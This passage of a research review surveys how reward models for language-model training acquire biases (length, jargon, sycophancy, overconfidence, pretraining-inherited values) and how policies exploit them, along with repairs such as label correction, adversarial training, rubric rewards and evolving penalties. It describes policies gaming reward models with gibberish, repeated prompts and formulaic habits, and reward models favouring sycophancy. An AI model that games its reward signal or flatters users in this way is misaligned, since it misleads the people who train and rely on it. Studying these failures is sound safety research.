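Tracing a reward model's preference to its source also requires knowing which responses were labelled as better in its training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 training pairs. When only one response had a list structure, it was labelled as better 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, 54.4% of the time. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlations in the training labels were close to those in the new human votes.

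The reward models chose jargon 47.5% of the time, more than twice as often as the people in the study did. They may have learned this from their training labels rather than failed to generalize, since their rate was much closer to that of the labels. The case for generalization error is stronger for length and vagueness, which the reward models favoured even though neither the labels nor the people in the study seemed to. There may be no error to explain for structure, since the reward models, the labels and the people in the study all favoured it.

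Most of the training labels were not human choices, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them that way. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the dataset and includes a table of who or what judged each part of the first version.

| Source of the verdict | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, another reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| Human annotators | 13,930 | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |

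The four reward models used a later version of the dataset, so the exact shares may differ. About half of the human-labeled pairs came from helpfulness ratings, and the rest came from labels of whether a prompt was harmful and whether the response refused it, so even these pairs were not direct comparisons.

The gap between −0.12 and +0.36 therefore combines two differences. ArmoRM and GPT-4 may have had different preferences from the people in the study, and the trained reward models may have had different preferences from ArmoRM and GPT-4. Having ArmoRM score the same rewritten pairs would largely separate the two. If ArmoRM also scores the jargon higher, the reward models' preference for it came from their labels; otherwise, the preference arose during training or existed before it.

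The human votes have weaknesses too. Online workers judged four of the features, but three of the researchers judged vagueness because the questions needed technical knowledge. They were not neutral voters, since they had chosen questions for which preferring a vague answer would be a clear flaw. The rewritten answers also differ from ordinary ones. A naturally longer answer often contains more information, but GPT-4o was instructed to make answers longer and change nothing else, so people can reasonably like long answers in ordinary data and dislike padded ones in the experiment. The instruction listed in the appendix for removing list structure is actually one for removing agreeable language, which is probably a copying error.

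### Adding counterexamples to the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds training examples where the losing response has an unwanted feature. They took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the chosen response as the winner. For each feature they fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs, and for structure and jargon they added 250 ordinary examples. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

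| Feature | How often reward models chose the feature | How often they disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

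The reward models' preferences moved clearly closer to people's on vagueness and jargon. On structure and sycophancy they may have moved further away, because the new pairs always penalize the feature and the reward models had not overrated either one. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

The improvement does not show where the biases came from, because the added pairs would counteract a bias toward jargon whether it came from the labels, pretraining or bad generalization. The pairs also add new information, since the earlier training data did not cover how to score a jargon-filled version of a rejected answer.

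### Using questions with known answers

When a question has a correct answer, a reward model can be checked against that answer instead of human votes. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models this way in *One Bias After Another*. Three came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and shared a training procedure but not a base model, the language model a developer starts from. The fourth came from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

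In a test with school mathematics problems, each reward model compared an incorrect answer with a correct one, which was either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. DeBERTa favoured padding. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think the developers overcorrected. If so, this bias came largely from the data. But the older and newer models also differ in many other ways.

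All five reward models also undervalued expressions of uncertainty. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". They preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge.

The results on sycophancy allow a rough comparison between the effect of the base model and the effect of what comes after it. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The three Skywork models switched to the user's answer on 24%, 31% and 43% of questions. They had the same training procedure, so the differences must come mainly from their base models, which varied in both size and family. The Allen Institute's model and the Skywork model with the 31% rate both started from Llama 3.1 8B, but the Allen Institute's model followed the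 user on 58% of questions. That gap must come mainly from the preference data and the training. Each model had its own set of questions, so these comparisons are approximate.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove each bias by editing the network's internal activations. They averaged the activations separately over examples with and without a feature, and took the difference as the direction that represents the feature. Removing each activation's component along this direction reduced the length and uncertainty biases in every model and the position bias in some, with little effect on overall accuracy. The method failed for sycophancy because whenever it made a reward model less likely to accept wrong suggestions, it also made the model less likely to accept correct ones or did some other harm.

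This method can't identify the source of a bias either, because a single direction could represent something learned from labels or in pretraining. But one of the Skywork models accepted 96% of correct suggestions and only 24% of wrong ones, so reward models can at least partly distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones.

### Preferences left over from pretraining

A reward model usually starts as a language model pretrained on a huge amount of text, and some of its preferences may come from that stage, before it is trained on any comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found such preferences by having reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Among ten leading reward models, those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores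 to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models gave to these words, before any training on preferences. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training but did not close. With a different dataset, the two models came close together only after roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, remained different even then.

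These leftovers from the base model are a form of underspecification. Few comparisons in a typical dataset bear on whether love is greater than freedom, so training is unlikely to change the answer the network started with. The leftovers count as generalization error by the relabelling test, because correcting the labels on the same pairs would probably not remove them. They still deserve separate treatment, because a developer might remove them by choosing a different base model.

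Christian and colleagues do not show that the inherited preferences are exploitable, because neither "love" nor "freedom" is a bad answer and one-word replies are unlike what a chatbot normally writes. But their result makes it harder to interpret the shared exploits that Eisenstein and colleagues found. If reward models from the same family inherit the same preferences, the members of an ensemble from that family will share them, just as they would share a bias learned from the labels.

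Pretraining can also affect the labels. When a reward model such as ArmoRM supplies most of the labels in a dataset, any preferences it inherited from its base model become part of the next reward model's training data.

### An experiment that could separate the three sources

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on human comparisons and optimizes a policy against it. One can then ask how often the new policy's answers beat the old policy's, according to three different standards. The first is the reward model's prediction. The second is the verdict of the original raters, working under the same conditions as when they supplied the labels. The third is the verdict of careful judges who have plenty of time and can check facts. If R, H and T are the log-odds of the new policy winning by each standard, then

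$$R - T = (R - H) + (H - T)$$

The left side is the total amount by which the reward model overrates the new policy. R − H is the reward model's generalization error, and H − T is the raters' own error. If the reward model predicts that the new policy wins 90% of the time, but the raters choose it 70% of the time and the careful judges 55%, then R is 2.20, H is 0.85 and T is 0.20. Of the total overrating of 2.00, 1.35 comes from generalization error and 0.65 from label error.

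To measure the effect of pretraining, the developer would repeat the experiment with base models from several families and several seeds for each. Differences in R − H between seeds would be due to chance in training, and consistent differences between families would be due to the base models. An error common to every family could come from gaps in the comparisons, the training method, or patterns that all the base models learned from similar web text. To distinguish these causes, the developer would have to change the pretraining text, for example by removing most of the lists. This is feasible on a small scale, since Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained their own models of up to 3 billion parameters.

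This calculation describes one policy and does not predict the effect of better labels. When a reward model greatly extends a slight bias of its raters, for example, most of the overrating appears in R − H, but correcting the labels could remove nearly all of it. A reward model trained on corrected labels would also lead to a different policy, which might find a different exploit. The experiment therefore also needs the relabelling test, with the careful judges supplying the corrected labels for each base model.

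The human judgements would be affordable for a single policy, because about 400 comparisons would measure each win rate to within 5 percentage points. Carefully relabelling tens of thousands of training pairs would cost far more, and the careful judges would still make mistakes. Afrin and Shihab's proof implies that any error the judges shared with the raters and the reward model would be undetectable. Mathematics, programming and factual questions are the easiest places to start, because researchers can check the judges against proofs, tests and records. These subjects are less useful for studying tone, tact or the right amount of detail, where people's preferences are the only standard.

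## Do better labels or better training make reward models harder to exploit?

Careful relabelling is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to repair the labels, or to improve training without changing them. Each attempt can serve as a partial version of the relabelling test only if someone then optimizes a policy against the resulting reward model and checks whether true quality still falls while the score rises. Most studies of better labels stop before this step and report accuracy or a win rate.

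### Correcting noisy labels with a few clean ones

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines many noisy labels with a small clean set. It uses good-or-bad verdicts on single responses instead of comparisons, because products collect likes and clicks more easily. The labels have two error rates, both of which vary between responses: μ, the chance that a good response is labeled bad, and ν, the chance that a bad response is labeled good. For example, people can judge an answer that gets a requested meeting time wrong much more easily than they can weigh practical advice against sympathy.

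A small network estimates the two rates for each response, which makes it possible to work backwards from the noisy label to an estimate of the true one. The network trains until these estimates match the clean labels on similar responses. The reward model then minimizes a corrected loss, which for a response labelled good is

$$\tilde\ell = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_{\text{good}} - \mu\,\ell_{\text{bad}}}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

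The two losses on the right are the ordinary losses for a good and a bad label. With μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1, the corrected loss is 1.5 times the loss for "good" minus 0.5 times the loss for "bad". A matching formula covers responses labelled bad. If the estimated rates are right, the errors cancel on average and training has the same target as with clean labels. However, the correction increases variance. When both rates are 0.4, the multipliers grow to 3 and −2, so each label has a larger and more erratic effect.

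To test CleanRM, Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, at rates that depended on the response. On HelpSteer, ordinary training gave an R² of −0.187 against clean test labels, which is worse than predicting the average every time. CleanRM raised it to 0.343. A version that assumed one error rate for all responses reached 0.100, so letting the rate vary accounted for nearly half of the gain.

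They also trained policies against reward models for safety. With a Qwen policy, the safety score on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, rose from 0.665 under the uncorrected reward model to 0.794 under CleanRM. With a Llama policy, it rose from 0.522 to 0.696. So label errors can make a policy worse, but a final safety score does not show whether the policy exploited the uncorrected reward model or just received a weak signal from it.

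CleanRM could in principle also remove systematic label error. If users tend to like flattery, ν is high for flattering responses, and clean labels from careful judges would reveal this. The experiments do not test this possibility, because they treat the datasets' own labels as clean and simulate the noise.

### Ignoring labels that do not fit

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proposes Hölder-DPO, a method that needs no clean labels. It is a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), so it trains the policy without a separate reward model. In ordinary DPO, a pair's weight in training is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice. A flipped label therefore gets the most weight when the model gives it a probability near zero. According to the paper's analysis,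 Hölder-DPO multiplies the weight of a flipped label by p raised to a power γ, normally 2. At p = 0.05, this reduces the weight from 0.95 to about 0.002.

After training, the method estimates the share of mislabelled pairs and flags the pairs with the lowest p. Fujisawa and colleagues tested it on a movie-review task with 40% of the labels flipped. The method estimated that only 24% of all pairs were mislabelled, but 93% of the pairs it flagged had been flipped. Raising γ to 8 increased the estimate to 44% and lowered precision to 79%. In HH-RLHF, with no flips added, the default setting gave an estimate of about 25%, which presumably also depends on γ.

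Removing the flagged HH-RLHF pairs raised the GPT-4-judged win rate for every training method tested. Many of the removed pairs had prompts that a chatbot should refuse and two responses that both complied. A rater who has to choose between two unacceptable answers may have no preference to report, so "mislabelled" describes such pairs poorly. The win rates also do not show whether quality would have fallen with longer training.

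The method relies on a well-trained model giving flipped labels almost no probability. This assumption fails when two responses have similar scores, because an honest rater will often choose the slightly lower-scoring one. The method also misses biases that most raters share, as does Cleanlab.

Discarding surprising labels could even make generalization worse. Suppose the longer answer is better in 95% of training pairs and the model has learned to reward length. The other 5%, where the shorter answer is better, are the only evidence against that rule. The method would discount their labels as likely mistakes because they contradict the model's predictions.

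### Teaching people to judge as the learner assumes

Labels can also mislead a reward model because people judge by a different rule from the one the training formula assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people judge rather than change the formula. Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple driving game, in which players lose 1 point for each move, gain 1 for each coin and gain 50 for reaching the goal. They then compared short stretches of driving.

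Suppose one car drives three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, scoring −2, while another drives three moves towards the goal, scoring −3. The usual formula, partial return, adds up the points and ranks the first car higher. A formula based on regret, meaning how many points a driver's decisions lose compared with perfect play, ranks the second car higher, because the first ends up six moves further from the goal and gains only one coin.

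Teaching people to use either regret or partial return, with ten participants in each group, made their choices follow that rule more closely. The researchers then learned a reward from the choices and computed the best possible policy for it. This is a stricter test than accuracy because full optimization exposes serious errors in the learned reward if they affect the best policy. Rewards learned from people trained to use regret led to near-perfect play more often than rewards from an untrained group. Training people to use partial return gave comparatively poor results, although it made their labels fit the formula better.

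The regret training also did not carry over to a second game with different rules. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the cause, and those participants did report more trouble concentrating. The two rules for judging differ only over a sequence of decisions, so the method has little bearing on comparisons of single chatbot answers. It may matter more for long conversations and for agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

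### Training on responses that fool the model

Remedies for generalization error leave the existing labels alone and add examples where the reward model is likely to fail. Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, finds those examples by training a policy to attack the reward model. The attacker's own reward is

$$r_1(y) - \lambda\, r_2(y)$$

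where r₁ is the target model's score, r₂ is the score from a second reward model, and λ is around 10. This reward applies only if the target scores the response above its average for ordinary answers to the prompt. The attacker thus looks for responses that the target likes and the other model strongly dislikes.

Bukharin and colleagues then paired each successful attack with an ordinary answer and labeled the ordinary answer as better, without asking a person. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

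In a synthetic test, the attacker found a response for each of 128 prompts that the target reward model scored above average and the gold reward scored far below average. A policy trained too long against the target produced such responses on about 1% of prompts. In attacks on leading public models, one model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation.

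The corrective pairs still helped against ordinary optimization. In the synthetic experiment, they raised the peak gold reward only slightly but prevented most of the later decline. All the original labels came from the gold reward, so the improvement cannot have come from removing mistakes in them. With human preference data and language models as judges, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

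Disagreement between reward models was more useful for finding training examples than for judging ordinary responses. Its correlation with gold reward was −0.70 among the attacker's responses but only −0.05 among ordinary ones. This may be one reason why ensembles, which use disagreement or averaging while the policy trains, give only partial protection. Like ensembles, however, Adv-RM misses any response that both reward models overrate.

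### Does protection against one attack carry over to others?

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin tested this on reward models and two kinds of search-engine model in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026). They made small changes to training texts, such as typos, swapped words or an inserted irrelevant sentence, and penalized the model whenever a changed text scored higher than the original. In another method, they perturbed the numbers that represent each word inside the network.

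Training against one kind of change often gave little protection against another. A combination of four methods worked best overall; paraphrase training helped little and was left out. The table shows how often an attacker could edit a rejected response until it outscored the preferred one, before and after combined training of a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The attacker had up to 512 steps, and the average counts each failed attack as 512 steps.

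| Type of edit | Attacks that succeeded | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and shuffled words | 93.3% → 62.7% | 98 → 276 |
| Word swaps chosen using the model's gradients | 95.3% → 64.7% | 94 → 272 |
| Word swaps that fit the context | 99.3% → 97.0% | 49 → 83 |

The most natural-looking edits were the hardest to defend against, which matters because a policy writes natural-looking text. Average accuracy on two reward model tests hardly changed, going from 63.3% to 62.9%.

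Tamber and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter policies against reward models of the same size. Policies trained against the more robust reward models drifted less from their starting point than those trained against standard ones. A language model judge chose the first group's answers 46.3% of the time and the second group's 42.6% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. With a heavier penalty on drift, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%.

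These gains are modest, and no curve shows how true quality changed during training. Less drift could mean that the policy found fewer ways to exploit the reward model, or that the robust model's scores were closer together, which has the same effect as a heavier penalty on drift. The researchers put all scores on a common scale beforehand, but only for responses from the starting policy, so the second explanation remains possible. The most heavily trained reward model provides stronger evidence. It predicted human choices slightly worse than the standard model, yet its policies still won, so its advantage did not come from better accuracy.

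### A reward model that cannot express the bias

Developers can also change what a reward model is able to learn. Allowing preference cycles gives it more freedom, but earlier results suggested that this may worsen exploitation of length. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts what the model can learn. It turns Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 separately scored behaviours, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A language model scores each response on the relevant items, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores, with weights fitted to preference rankings.

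Some label errors show up in the weights. A Gemma model ranked responses according to the principles, which discourage sycophancy, but the sycophancy weight fitted to its rankings was positive. A developer can change such a weight, or prevent it with a sign constraint, which keeps the weights for undesirable behaviours at or below zero. When the researchers penalized sycophancy more heavily, the trained models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, including for types of text that were not in the training data.

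A second experiment put a known bias into the labels. Models had to recommend one of two jobs to a person, and the researchers switched each label that went against gender stereotypes with probability q. If the original labels were evenly split, q = 0.5 would make 75% of them favour the stereotype. A standard reward model can fit that preference with a score difference of 1.1. Policies trained with standard reward models became much more stereotyped as q rose, and the bias spread to movie recommendations. Policies trained with rubric rewards changed little.

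The rubric has an item for treating men and women differently, but the item does not record who benefits, so no weight on it can favour stereotyped advice over advice that reverses the stereotype. Training on the biased labels could therefore give the model almost no preference for stereotyped advice, except through other items that happened to correlate with the stereotype. Rubric models without sign constraints did just as well, so the protection in this experiment came from the choice of items.

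These results show that training can sometimes correct label error without new labels. However, the reward model also cannot learn any good preference that the rubric leaves out. The experiments also do not test exploitation under strong optimization, because Gaebler and colleagues picked the best response from a fixed set of candidates and trained the policy to imitate it. The policy therefore could not search for responses that the scoring language model would wrongly rate highly. They acknowledge that behaviour missing from the rubric could become a new target for optimization.

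### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed this kind of shift after a common fix. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against a leading reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8 points per 100 tokens, average responses shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

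Lamparth and colleagues explain that expressions of doubt make answers longer and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. When length is penalized, leaving out doubt therefore raises the reward in two ways. Their explanation fits the rise in confidence, but that rise is small compared with a 15-point drop in accuracy. Some of the drop may come from brevity itself, if the policy left out facts or reasoning that it needed.

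They also prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can certify that a repair worked, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. Suppose a reward model no longer favours length but still overrates confident answers. This does little harm with a policy that sounds confident only when it is right. Another policy may readily produce confident guesses, and optimization will push it towards them. The test responses are the same in both cases, so the reward model gets the same score. Distinguishing the two outcomes requires optimizing a policy before and after the repair, then measuring both its quality and its other habits.

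None of the papers on the 30 repairs they surveyed reports enough to do this. They retested one repair, which adjusts scores for length. Across five reward models, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled all prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models now favoured shorter ones. In one case, using the adjusted scores to choose the best of several answers to school mathematics problems lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

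### Why retraining on exploits did not end them

If repairs fall short because they target one bias at a time, a developer might collect every exploit a policy finds and retrain the reward model on all of them. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, for a system that replies to patients in mental health counselling. Their original reward model was trained on about 30,000 examples based on clinical psychologists' judgements.

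A method called Dynalize had already produced a list of exploits. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's responses and looks for habits that the reward model seems to favour. It describes at most one new habit each time, and a second model subtracts half a point from any response that shows a habit on the list. In counselling, the habits included opening with "Okay" and stacking several questions together. In a separate story-writing task, training without penalties led to nearly every story containing the word "galactic".

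The table gives scores on outside benchmarks at each policy's best point and after 200 steps.

| Task | Reward model alone | With evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 3.80 |
| Stories | 58.9 → 54.8 | 62.1 → 60.5 |

Baldo and colleagues made about 15,000 new pairs to retrain the counselling reward model. In each pair, the losing response showed at least one listed habit and the winning response showed none. Test accuracy went from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they optimized a new policy against the retrained model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and most of the exploits were new.

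This result does not necessarily contradict Adv-RM, in which the attacker found no more exploits after two rounds of a similar procedure. That attacker searched only for responses on which two reward models disagree, so a policy in ordinary training could still exploit errors that the models share. Adv-RM also only postponed the decline in quality. The retrained counselling model could have done the same, since Baldo and colleagues report that quality fell but not whether it fell later than before.

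Their method of choosing winning responses may also have preserved old errors, because each winner had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model. If that model overrated some habit not yet on the list, the winners would tend to have it, and training on the new pairs would lead the retrained model to reward it again. Adv-RM only required winners to score above average. It also added far fewer pairs, and Bukharin and colleagues found that adding more than about 1,000 made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because their attacks were too similar.

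The exploits differed in whether a single reply was enough to show the fault. Gibberish is bad wherever it appears, so a reward model learns something correct from a pair that marks it as the loser. Opening a reply with "Okay" is harmless on its own but tiresome when repeated, and the counselling policy came to do it in about 60% of its replies. A reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect that frequency. Even a perfect model of the psychologists' verdicts on single replies might slightly favour "Okay", and optimization would then make the policy overuse it. Scores on the counselling benchmark did fall most on the scale that covers repeated phrases and formulaic structure.

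Baldo and colleagues trained another policy on up to four consecutive replies so that the reward model could see more of the conversation and detect repetition, but quality still fell as the reward rose. Dynalize works better because it adds penalties as the policy changes, but it can respond only to habits that have already appeared, and its policies also ended slightly below their best.
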